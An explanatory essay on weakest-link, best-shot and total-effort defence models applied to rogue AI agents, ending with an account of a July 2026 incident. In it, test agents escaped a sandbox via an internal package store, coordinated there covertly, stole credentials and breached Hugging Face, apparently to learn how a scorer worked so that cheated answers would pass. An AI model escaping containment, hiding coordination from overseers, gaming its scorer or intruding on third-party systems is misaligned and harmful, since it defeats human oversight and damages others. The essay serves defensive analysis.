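# Weakest-link and best-shot defence against rogue AI agents

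## Weakest-link, best-shot and total-effort defence

When many people defend against a common danger, economists classify the defence by how their efforts combine. A *best-shot* defence is as good as the strongest defender. A *weakest-link* defence is as good as the least-guarded target. A *total-effort* defence depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. The categories date from the 1980s, when the standard examples were floods and missiles. They also bear on a newer question in AI safety, which is whether people are safe from a rogue agent if defenders have stronger AI systems than it does.

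Whether a defence is weakest-link, best-shot or total-effort depends on the job the defenders have to do. One excellent system may be enough to find a flaw in a widely used program, but it does not protect a hospital that never installs the repair.

### Rogue agents, leads and thresholds

A *rogue AI agent* is an AI system that acts on its own over many steps, outside what its developer or operator authorised and outside their effective control. The term does not imply malice. For example, an agent that a company sets to tidy up its code would be rogue if it copied itself to a rented server and kept running there after the company switched off the original. A hacking program that follows a criminal's instructions is also dangerous, but it is not rogue because someone is still directing it.

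The *capability lead* is how far the best AI available to defenders is ahead of the rogue agent, in ability or in months. Nobody can measure it for an agent that doesn't exist yet. A rough guide is the gap between the best closed models, which outsiders can use only through an interface the developer controls, and the best *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In the first months of 2026, the research group Epoch AI put this gap at four months on average, or eight points on its index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap seems to be a little longer for hacking skill, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* places recent open models level with closed ones released four to seven months earlier,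 down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026. All these figures apply to an agent that runs on an open-weight model, whereas defenders would have no lead over a runaway copy of the best model in the world.

The *danger threshold* is the fixed level of ability at which an agent can cause a given harm, however strong other systems are. For example, security fixes for the Firefox browser can become public before the repaired version reaches users, and anyone who studies a fix can try to work back to the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that was not the best available at the time, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack needed a single click from the victim and cost roughly 1,000 dollars to produce.

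A defender can still have the lead on the day the agent crosses the threshold, because the lead depends on how two AI systems compare and the threshold on whether one system can do a particular task.

### Protection as a public good

Economists call something a *public good* if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can shut out the people who did not pay. Protection from a shared disaster often qualifies. *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (Econ Focus, Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, 2015) gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. Whoever deflects it saves everyone in its path, including those who contributed nothing, and protecting one person leaves no less protection for the others. Stopping a rogue agent is also a public good whenever the agent could have hurt many people. Both invite *free riding*, because each potential victim can hope that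 somebody else will pay.

In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that the amount of a public good need not be the sum of what individuals put in, as the textbook theory assumed. He proposed letting the rule that turns contributions into one common level vary from case to case. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, credit him with the rule's technical name, the "social composition function". A plainer name is *aggregation rule*.

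### The three rules

Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the contributions of n defenders, and X for the protection that every one of them gets.

Under total effort, also called summation, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Econ Focus uses the example of cutting greenhouse gases. Preventing a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions helps equally, whichever country does it.

Under the weakest-link rule, X equals the smallest contribution, min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Hirshleifer illustrated this with a low-lying island named Anarchia, an example Brooks retells in detail in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each inhabitant builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. Once the sea tops the lowest dike, it floods the whole island, so any extra height on the other dikes is wasted.

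Under the best-shot rule, X is the largest contribution, max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Hirshleifer's example was a ring of anti-missile batteries around a city, all firing at a single incoming warhead. One hit saves the city, however many others miss. Asteroid defence works the same way, since one successful interception protects the whole planet.

If three defenders contribute 2, 5 and 9 units, everyone gets 2 units of protection under weakest-link, 9 under best-shot and 16 under total effort. The same contributions therefore give eight times as much protection under total effort as under weakest-link.

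Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to computer security, to model how much effort people volunteer. It illustrates them with city walls. Under total effort, the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' combined labour. Under weakest link, the wall is uneven and attackers come over at its lowest point. Under best shot, there are several walls and only the highest matters. The layout of the defence, not just the nature of the enemy, does much to determine which rule applies.

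### Chains and backups

Reliability engineers use different names for the same structures. A *series* system fails if any part fails, like a chain with a broken link, while a *parallel* system fails only if all its parts fail, like a load hanging from several chains, each strong enough to hold it. A lecture from James Madison University gives each part the value 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. The state of a series system is then the minimum of those values, as in Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, and the state of a parallel system is the maximum, as in his best-shot rule. Hausken (2002), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory*, joined the two fields by treating the reliability of series, parallel and summation systems as a public good.

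The engineers also assign each component a probability of working. The lecture's example of a series system is a path through four network routers, which work with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. If they fail independently, the whole path works with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.45, well below the 0.7 of the worst router. If four servers with the same probabilities run in parallel, and any one of them can run a website, the site fails only if all four do. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.0006, so the site works with probability 0.9994, well above the 0.9 of the best server. A weakest-link defence with many uncertain links is therefore less reliable than its worst link, and each new link reduces its reliability further, while a best-shot defence becomes more reliable with each additional try.

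That calculation depends heavily on failures being independent. TU Delft's *System Reliability*, a civil engineering textbook, explains that when parts tend to fail together, a series system becomes safer and a parallel system becomes less safe. Suppose two barriers back each other up and each fails one time in ten. Both fail one time in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but one time in ten if they always fail together. This matters for AI defence because several defenders may well rely on the same model. If that model cannot recognise a certain trick, a second defender running it adds little protection against that trick.

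Real systems nest one structure inside another. A ring of dikes is a series system, since a breach in any segment floods the land behind it. A second ring inside the first is parallel to it, although each ring is still a series of segments. Other systems fall between series and parallel because they need a certain number of their parts, but not all. In the lecture from James Madison University, a disk array runs as long as at least four of its eight disks work. If each disk works with probability 0.95, the array is almost certain to run.

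In *Special versus general protection and attack of parallel and series components*, Hausken (2017) found that in a two-component model the defender prefers the components in parallel and the attacker prefers them in series. Defenders who can choose the layout may therefore gain more from adding a second layer of defence than from strengthening the first.

### Weaker-link and better-shot

Few real tasks depend only on the smallest or the largest contribution. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, think these pure forms are uncommon among international problems and use softened versions. In a *weaker-link* task, the smallest contribution matters most, the next smallest matters less, and so on. Their examples include pest control and protection against computer viruses on a shared network, where a careful user gains something from her own precautions even if her colleagues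 take none. In a *better-shot* task, the largest contribution matters most but the others still count. For example, Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin developed rival polio vaccines, and the world benefited from having both.

In one of Arce and Sandler's weaker-link examples, two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units. If one contributes a single unit and the other none, each gets a benefit of 2, before costs. A second unit raises that benefit to 3 if it comes from the same country, and to 4 if it comes from the other. Under a strict weakest-link rule, the first country's units would produce no benefit until the other country also contributed. In their better-shot example, the benefit starts at 4, and a second unit raises it to 7 if it comes from the first country but only to 6 if it comes from the other.

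Two formulas cover the ground between the extremes. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and attached a weight to each:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, this is total effort. If the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0, it is weakest-link. Weights that fall gradually give something in between: with weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the contributions of 2, 5 and 9 produce 6.75. Cornes and Hartley use a formula that reaches the best-shot end as well. In its simplest form it is

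X = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the number ρ works as a dial. At ρ = 1 the three contributions give their sum, 16. At ρ = 5 they give 9.1, close to the largest, and at ρ = −5 they give 2.0, which is practically the smallest. Nobody has measured ρ for a defence against AI agents, and false precision would be easy here. What the formula does establish is that "weakest-link or best-shot?" is a question of degree.

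### One agent, several rules

The aggregation rule depends on the task rather than the threat. In *A conceptual framework for understanding global and transnational public goods for health*, Sandler and Arce (2002) therefore classify health-promoting activities rather than diseases. Developing a vaccine and keeping an infection from spreading across borders can follow different rules even when both concern the same germ.

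Deflecting an asteroid is also a best-shot task, but somebody must first spot it far enough ahead, and astronomers have found only a fraction of the asteroids in the solar system. In 2013 one about 20 metres across exploded over Russia without warning and injured as many as 1,500 people, as Econ Focus recounts. Even the best interceptor would not have been launched, because nobody saw the asteroid coming. Searching the sky looks more like a total-effort task, because each telescope can cover a part that the others miss. Since deflection requires detection, failure at either task is enough for disaster.

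Defending against a rogue agent likewise involves several tasks at once. Noticing it may take only one sharp observer, while keeping it out of a group of connected networks may take competent work by everyone who runs one. A large capability lead can be decisive for noticing the agent but nearly irrelevant to keeping it out.

The rule for a task can also change when a defender finds another way of doing it. This is Brooks's main objection to the island story. He divides a square island between two owners, so that each has a coast two side-lengths long. If one owner refuses to build, the other can run a dike along their shared boundary and enclose her own land. She then has to build three side-lengths instead of two, but her safety no longer depends on him. If he later builds on his coast, the two will have built five side-lengths in all, when four would have enclosed the whole island. This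 option isn't available against a harm that spreads through the air, but computer networks allow something similar. A firm that cuts its connection to a careless supplier loses some convenience but no longer depends on the supplier's defences.

### Whether the attacker can find the weak link

The sea presses on the whole length of a dike at once and comes in at the lowest point, but an intelligent attacker has to look for that point. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) models an attacker and a defender who commit their forces without seeing each other's choices, with the larger force winning at each target. In the weakest-link version, where the defender must hold every target, the attacker strikes at most one, chosen at random. If the defender needs to hold only one target, the attacker must attack all of them or none. In a laboratory experiment on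 the weakest-link version, participants playing the attacker hit a single random target more than 80% of the time. The theoretical result depends on the larger force winning each fight. When luck plays a larger part, attacking every target is the best strategy in theory, although fewer than 30% of the attacks in the experiment were of this kind.

Cybercrime shows how much protection an attacker's ignorance can give. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, starts from the common doctrine that a defender must block every possible attack. He asks why, in that case, everyone isn't hacked every day, since most people ignore most security advice. Part of his answer is that two billion internet users would give even two million criminals a thousand potential victims each. The other part is that a criminal who works for money must gain more per attempt, on average and including failures,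 than an attempt costs. Suppose one user in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal breaks even if one attack in 20 succeeds. The criminal then needs some visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the profitable victims as among everyone else. Such signs are rare, and without them most of the vulnerable go unharmed.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that someone who attacks the whole internet at once faces a sum-of-effort defence. An attacker could get into a few bank accounts by guessing that the password is the name of the owner's dog, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost more than the accounts would yield. Each cautious user lowers the average return, and if it falls below the cost, the attack stops being worthwhile against careless users too. A badly guarded target is therefore a weakest link only if the attacker can find it for less than it would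 yield.

This comfort may not extend far to rogue AI agents. Herley limits the argument to attackers who want money, and much of their difficulty lies in turning a stolen password into cash that the bank cannot recover. An agent looking for a computer to run on succeeds as soon as it gets in. Herley also notes that the old doctrine applies again if attacks cost nothing, and AI lowers their cost. Criminals could not scale up the work of researching victims one by one, but a language model can do it cheaply and in many copies at once. An agent would still have to obtain computing power for the search, and attacks that touch millions of machines alert defenders everywhere. An agent that needs to stay hidden would have to search more narrowly and would miss some vulnerable machines.

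## How much a capability lead is worth under each rule

Suppose ten defenders contribute one unit of protection each, and one of them gets an AI system that raises its contribution to ten. Under the best-shot rule, everyone's protection goes from 1 to 10. Under total effort, it goes from 10 to 19. Under weakest-link, it stays at 1 because the other nine defenders still contribute one unit each.

Real defences work only some of the time, so it makes sense to redo this comparison with probabilities. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, because nobody knows how likely a given defender is to spot a rogue agent, or how likely a given network is to keep one out.

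### Ten hunters, one agent

Suppose several hunters are looking for the same agent and a single sighting is enough to stop it. If hunter i finds the agent with probability dᵢ, and each hunter's luck is independent of the others', then

P(agent missed) = (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

If ten hunters each have an independent 10% chance of finding the agent, the probability that they all miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If one of them gets a much better system and its chance rises to 90%, that probability falls to 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 4%, even though the other nine have not improved. Raising the best hunter's chance to 99% lowers it to 0.4%. Under the best-shot rule, every tenfold cut in the best hunter's failure rate cuts the group's failure rate tenfold, so everyone gets the full benefit of the lead.

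By the same formula, ten copies of the 90% system would miss only one agent in ten billion. That figure isn't credible, because the formula assumes that the copies fail independently, and copies of one model share its blind spots. Suppose the system misses 10% of agents, half of them by chance and half because they use a disguise that the model can't detect. Two copies then miss 5.3% of all agents, and ten copies or a thousand miss 5.0%. Adding one system that uses a different model and catches half of the disguised agents would reduce this to 2.5%. After the first copy or two, defenders gain more from adding a second kind of system than from adding further copies of the best one, even if the second kind is weaker overall.

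Shared blind spots can also make the weaker hunters useless. If the nine hunters with a 10% catch rate catch only agents that the strong hunter also catches, the group misses 10% of agents instead of 4%.

### A thousand targets

Now suppose the agent tries a thousand networks and needs to get into only one. If it gets into network i with probability qᵢ, again independently, then

P(no breach) = (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

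If 950 of the networks are well guarded, with a 0.1% chance of a breach each, and 50 are badly guarded, with a 5% chance each, the probability that none is breached is 0.999⁹⁵⁰ × 0.95⁵⁰, or about 3%. Defenders with a capability lead can raise that probability, but how much depends on which networks they use it to protect.

| Improvement | Chance of no breach |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Risk ten times lower at the 950 strong targets | 7% |
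| Risk zero at the 950 strong targets | 8% |
| Risk halved at the 50 weak targets | 11% |
| Risk ten times lower at the 50 weak targets | 30% |
| Risk ten times lower at all 1,000 targets | 71% |

Halving the risk at the 50 weak networks would prevent more expected breaches than defending the 950 strong ones perfectly. The strong networks account for 0.95 expected breaches in total (950 × 0.001) and the weak ones for 2.5 (50 × 0.05). The weak networks are only one in twenty, but they account for nearly three quarters of expected breaches, and improving defences elsewhere does not prevent those breaches.

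Coverage, the share of targets that the strongest defence reaches, therefore matters more than the size of the lead, and it is most important to cover the weak targets. If 95% of networks install a security product but the missing 5% are the badly guarded ones, the product raises the chance of no breach by only four percentage points. Badly guarded networks are probably often the ones left out, since an organisation that is slow to adopt a new defence is likely to have neglected the old ones too.

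Correlation has the opposite effect here from the one it had on the hunters. If the 50 weak networks all run the same software, so that either all of them are breached or none are, the agent gets one 5% chance at them instead of 50, and the probability of no breach rises from 3% to 37%. But an agent that does get in gets into all 50.

Some defences reach every target at once. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, call this an infrastructure investment, a single purchase, such as a command centre, that adds the same force on every front. In their model, two sides compete over n fronts, each front counts separately, and only one side can make the investment. That side's expected gain is nI − C, where I is the force added at each front and C is the price, while the other side's expected gain is zero. An investment that costs 20 and adds 5 units on each of 20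 fronts is worth 80. If it reached 200 fronts for the same price, it would be worth 980. A software update that installs itself on every machine is an investment of this kind, but a security system that each network must buy, configure and monitor is not, however good it is.

### Twenty fronts

Fixed probabilities leave out the fact that attackers and defenders both decide how much force to use and where. Economists describe this with a *contest success function*, which turns the two sides' forces at a target into their chances of winning it. In the simplest version, the lottery contest, each side's chance equals its share of the total force at that target. Suppose both sides have the same budget and spread it evenly over N fronts, and the defender's better AI makes each unit of its force count k times. Then

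P(defender holds one front) = k / (k + 1)

P(defender holds all N) = (k / (k + 1))ᴺ

With a multiplier of k = 2, the defender holds a single front 67% of the time but holds all of twenty fronts only 0.03% of the time. An even chance of holding all twenty requires a k of about 28. The required k rises by about 1.44 for each additional front, so a hundred fronts require a k of 144 and a thousand require 1,442, which is more than any plausible lead of a few months would provide.

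The result is much milder if losses add up, as they do when each breached network suffers its own damage and no single breach is a catastrophe. A defender with k = 2 then keeps two thirds of the fronts on average, however many there are. A moderate lead therefore brings a moderate benefit under this rule, which is the contest version of total effort.

The value of a lead also depends on how much luck affects the contest. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, adds a number m for the intensity of the contest. The defender's chance at one front becomes kᵐ / (kᵐ + 1), which is the same as the lottery at m = 1. At a very high m, the stronger side almost always wins. His example of low intensity is the trenches and machine guns of the First World War, and his example of high intensity is the tanks and aircraft of the Second. When intensity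 is high, even a small lead seems to be worth a lot. At m = 5, a defender with k = 2 holds one front 97% of the time and all twenty 54% of the time.

But this assumes that the attacker keeps spreading its force evenly, which would be a mistake at m = 5. If it puts everything into one front, it has 20 units there against the defender's effective 2 and is almost certain to break through. In the lottery contest, the attacker does better by spreading its force. If it concentrated, the defender would hold that front 2 times in 22, or 9% of the time, compared with a 0.03% chance of holding every front against an even spread. The attacker's best plan therefore depends on how much luck affects the outcome, and the defender's best plan depends on the attacker's.

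### What each side does when it can choose

Game theorists deal with this by looking for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. In models of weakest-link defence, the defender gains a prize if it holds all n targets, the attacker gains a prize if it takes at least one, and each side bears the cost of the force it uses. A capability lead lowers the cost of the defender's force, and Kovenock and Roberson point out that this has the same effect on behaviour as a larger prize. If the two prizes are equal, a defender whose force costs 1/k as much acts like one whose prize is k times as large.

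Clark and Konrad (2007) solved the game for the lottery contest in *Asymmetric Conflict*. Their attacker always attacks every target with equal force. If k is at least n − 1, the defender protects all the targets equally and holds each one with probability k / (k + 1), as in the simple formula. If k is smaller, the defender fights with probability k / (n − 1) and otherwise spends nothing. With twenty targets and k = 2, it fights only 2 times in 19.

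Surrendering at random is better for a weak defender than always fighting or never fighting. A weak defender who always fought on twenty fronts would, on average, spend more than the prize is worth. If it never fought, the attacker would get by with a token force, and the defender would then gain by fighting. In equilibrium, the defender fights some of the time, and its average gain from fighting is zero. Clark and Konrad conclude that with enough fronts the defender's expected gain is zero even if it has the advantage on every front.

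Kovenock and Roberson use a model in which the larger force always wins, and they measure the defender's strength with an index, α. For a plain weakest-link network with equal prizes, α is k / n, where n is the number of targets. If α is below 1, the defender leaves every target unguarded with probability 1 − α, which is 90% when k = 2 and n = 20. If α is above 1, the attacker launches no attack with probability 1 − 1/α.

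The table gives the defender's chance of keeping all twenty targets under each set of assumptions, with equal prizes in the two equilibrium models.

| Multiplier k | Equal budgets, spread evenly | Clark and Konrad | Kovenock and Roberson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03% | 4% | 5% |
| 5 | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| 10 | 15% | 19% | 25% |
| 20 | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| 40 | 61% | 61% | 75% |

In one of the two equilibrium models the attacker attacks everywhere, and in the other it attacks at most once. Even so, the defender needs a similar capability lead in both. For an even chance of keeping twenty targets, it needs a multiplier of between 20 and 28.

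Unequal prizes can change this a lot. A defender with ten times as much at stake as the attacker needs only a tenth of the lead, so k = 2 works like k = 20. People defending a hospital or a power grid may well value it ten times as much as a thief does. A breach's value to a rogue agent is much harder to estimate, especially if the agent needs a new computer to keep running.

### A test with students

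Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) tested both models on 96 Purdue University undergraduates in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*. Each round paired an attacker with a defender, who secretly divided tokens among four boxes. The instructions did not mention attack or defence. The defender won 200 tokens for holding all four boxes, and the attacker won 40 or 80 tokens, depending on the round, for taking at least one. Both lost the tokens they spent. Half of the students played the lottery version, and the other half played the version in which the larger force wins. Everyone played 40 rounds, took both roles, and faced a new, randomly chosen opponent in each round.

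Raising the attacker's prize from 40 to 80 has the same effect in theory as halving its costs, so the experiment also measures what a lead is worth. The change cuts the defender's advantage, k, from 5 to 2.5. In the lottery version, defenders kept all four boxes in 49% of rounds with the larger advantage and 32% with the smaller, compared with predictions of 48% and 26%. In the version where the larger force won, they kept all four in 67% and 32% of rounds, compared with predictions of 60% and 31%. The theory therefore predicted the value of a lead fairly well.

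The predictions about surrender were also fairly close. In the lottery version with the smaller advantage, defenders were predicted to abandon all four boxes 17% of the time and did so 12% of the time. Under the rule that the larger force wins, the prediction was 37.5% and the result was 30%. People apparently do surrender at random, as the mathematics predicts.

The attackers followed the theory less closely. They mostly attacked a single box, which is right when the larger force wins. In the lottery version they should have attacked all four boxes every time, but more than half the time they attacked one or none. Kovenock and colleagues suspect the attackers used a rule of thumb, attacking one box because winning one is enough.

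Attacking only one box probably cost the attackers money. Excluding attackers who spent more than twice the predicted amount, attacks on one box earned an average of 3.8 tokens with the small prize and 23.4 with the large one, while attacks on all four earned 6.7 and 29.5. The difference nearly disappears when all attacks are counted. Both sides also overspent, by 21% to 47% in the lottery version, where defenders with the smaller advantage lost 14 tokens a round when they should have broken even.

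It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI agents. A rogue agent might have learned the human rule of thumb from its training data. It might instead work out the best attack and carry it out on every target at once, which is easier for software than for a student with a few tokens, so defenders would be unwise to count on it making the students' mistake.

### The attacker has limits too

These models may look unfair to the defender, because a real attacker can make only so many attempts and has to find the weak targets first. Suppose the agent can make only twenty attempts on the thousand networks in the earlier example. Its chance of getting into at least one is about 7% if it picks networks at random, and 64% if it can tell which ones are weak and attacks only those. Hiding which networks are weak therefore helps the defender a great deal, which fits Herley's account of why most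 careless people never get hacked.

However, this doesn't make a lead useful if only the strong networks have it. An agent that attacks only weak networks never meets the defences of the other 950, so making those ten times better changes nothing. Making the weak networks ten times better cuts the agent's chance of success from 64% to 10%. Limited budgets also help the defender less than they seem to when the larger force wins each front. Kovenock and Roberson note that the defender can then be certain of holding every front only if it can match the attacker's whole budget on each one. With twenty fronts, that means twenty times the attacker's budget.

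A capability lead may also deter attacks. In the equilibrium where the larger force wins, an attacker that faces a defender with α = 2 attacks only half the time. With twenty targets and equal prizes, α = 2 requires k = 40, so only defenders who are already strong can rely on this kind of deterrence. It also works only on an attacker that would rather keep its resources than risk them, and an agent that expects its developer to switch it off anyway may have no reason to save them. A quiet period also doesn't prove that the attacker is weak. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that strategy alone could explain the long lulls between waves of terrorism, which others attribute to terrorists' lack of resources.

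Layered defence is a better answer. If the attacker must beat several barriers to take one target, that target counts for less in Kovenock and Roberson's index. With equal prizes and d layers at each of n targets,

α = k × d / n

Doubling the number of layers helps the defender exactly as much as doubling its lead. With twenty targets and k = 2, a second layer raises the defender's chance of keeping every target from 5% to 10%, five layers raise it to 25%, and ten raise it to 50%. In this model, the defender guards only one layer of each target at a time, but the attacker has to beat every layer because it doesn't know which one is guarded.

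Hausken finds that a defender does better to back up each part of a system than to duplicate the whole system. Suppose a service needs all twenty of its parts to work, and each part withstands an attack with probability 0.9. With an independent backup for every part, the service survives with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. With two complete copies of the service, the probability that at least one survives is only 23%. Both figures assume that the backups share no flaw.

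The best argument for optimism is that the attacker can face a weakest-link problem too. A rogue agent seldom has to do no more than break into a network. It may have to get past its developer's monitoring, steal a password, copy its own files out, find computing power, pay for it and stay hidden. If it needs all six steps and manages each with probability 0.8, the whole plan succeeds 26% of the time. Defenders who cut its chance at a single step from 80% to 8% reduce the plan's chance to 2.6%, and they can choose the step where their lead is largest.

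That argument holds only if the agent has no way around the step the defenders have blocked and is worse off after a failed attempt. An agent that can try the 2.6% plan twenty times without consequence has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure instead has a 50% chance of getting the agent noticed and stopped for good, its chance of ever succeeding is only about 5%, even with unlimited attempts. A good detector therefore makes every other barrier more valuable by limiting how many times the agent can try.

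### When both sides get stronger

A two-to-one lead can mean 2 units against 1 or 200 against 100, and AI is likely to make both attackers and defenders more capable. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, is sceptical of forecasts that new technology will tip the balance, and can point to death rates in conflict, which have no obvious long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. This seems right, because the number of deaths also depends on how often anyone chooses to attack, and in the models above a strong defence can deter attacks.

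Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give a reason to expect the balance to move even if the two sides' efforts stay in proportion. In several kinds of conflict, they argue, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Their main example for computer security is the hunt for *zero days*, flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users do not. Suppose a program contains N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender independently finds D. The expected number of zero days in the attacker's hands is

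A × (1 − D/N)

Suppose an attacker and a defender are equally good at finding flaws in a program that has 100. If each finds 10, the attacker ends up with 9 zero days. If each finds 50, it has 25. If each finds 90, it has 9 again, and once the defender has found all 100, the attacker has none. The number rises at first because the two mostly find different flaws, and later falls because the defender has missed hardly any.

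A lead lowers this hump but doesn't remove it. If the defender finds k flaws for every one the attacker finds, the attacker's expected number of zero days peaks at N/(4k). With N = 100, that is 12.5 for k = 2 and 2.5 for k = 10. Even 2.5 is enough for an attacker who needs only one working flaw, and the defender needs a k above 25 to keep the expected number below one throughout. For this task, a modest lead may be worth little in the middle of the race and a great deal near the end.

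The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. It also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although users still have to install the fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that correlated discoveries favour the defender. In the extreme case, both sides use similar tools and find the flaws in the same order, so a defender with any lead finds every flaw the attacker finds. Similar models therefore help the defence when attacker and defender look for the same flaws, even though they weaken it when several defenders look for one agent.

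The balance will turn in the defender's favour if a well-covered point is safe, safety at every point means safety overall, and the defender can cover every point with enough investment. Until every point is covered, the attacker can exploit the gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of France's Maginot Line, which did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, but might have held if both sides had had twice the resources. In the case of the thousand networks, full coverage is the doubtful condition. More investment closes the gaps only if some of it reaches the 50 weak networks, instead of all going to the other 950.

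Missile defence seems to lack this turning point. Suppose each interceptor stops its missile 90% of the time and a ship fires one at every incoming missile. On average, one missile gets through out of 10, and ten out of 100. If the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, only one out of 100 gets through, but an attacker with 1,000 missiles would again get ten through. The ship cannot keep adding interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Fraudulent messages from a rogue agent may be more like missiles than software flaws, because the agent can always write more and defenders can never finish finding them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and attacks that use pathogens for later work.

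## Detecting a rogue agent: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no access to the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI kept for internal research, but it still shut the agents out a week before OpenAI learned that they were its own. Finding a rogue agent looks like a pure best-shot task, in which a capability lead should help a great deal, but OpenAI's lead did not make it faster than Hugging Face in this case.

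### From the first notes to the break-in

In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on the incident with a timeline of events. Its test agents worked in a *sandbox*, an environment with no direct access to the internet. They could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent was given a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried and failed to get out through Artifactory, leaving a file there. On 12 May another agent, stuck without a different file, left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using the package store as a message board.

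By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the forbidden access and the messages that agents had left. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the training of a new, highly persistent model to 11 June, which means the new model could learn from those messages.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move around the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and it continued until the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline on 4 July. OpenAI then rebuilt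 Artifactory, closed the flaw and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

The intrusion into Hugging Face took a weekend. On Friday 10 July an agent found 14 users' credentials (keys that give access to an account) in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on Saturday, an agent used a malicious dataset to extract secrets from one of Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon another agent ran its first command on a production machine, and in under 13 hours the agents went from one machine to administrator access across several clusters of servers. By the time Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July, they had run code on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets, and had copied four private code repositories.

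Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around Artifactory, and the next day its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face about the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion. OpenAI then realised that the intrusion had probably come from its own test run, and said so publicly on 21 July.

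Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to the technical timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Of these, 7,677, or 44%, took place on 11 July, according to a daily count in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, carried out a separate investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board in the week of the attack, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released.

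After reading the agents' reasoning, METR's investigators concluded that the seven hundred agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Both companies had at first thought the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test, and nobody could have guessed the real motive from Hugging Face's logs alone. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours of opening the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task without solving it, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not included any such check in its version of the test.

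### Getting in through the weakest link

Keeping the agents out of Hugging Face was a weakest-link task. A few users had let their credentials leak, and the care that all the others took made no difference. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the entry to two flaws in the pipeline that processes uploaded datasets. Once the agents were inside, one shared credential gave them control of several clusters because, as noze recounts, somebody had given its account far too many rights.

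OpenAI's sandbox failed in the same way. Its network controls blocked the agents' direct connections, so the agents went through Artifactory, which had to stay reachable for them to install anything. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that with such a connection the environment was never truly sealed (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI later removed Artifactory from the environment, which can be easier than guarding a weak link.

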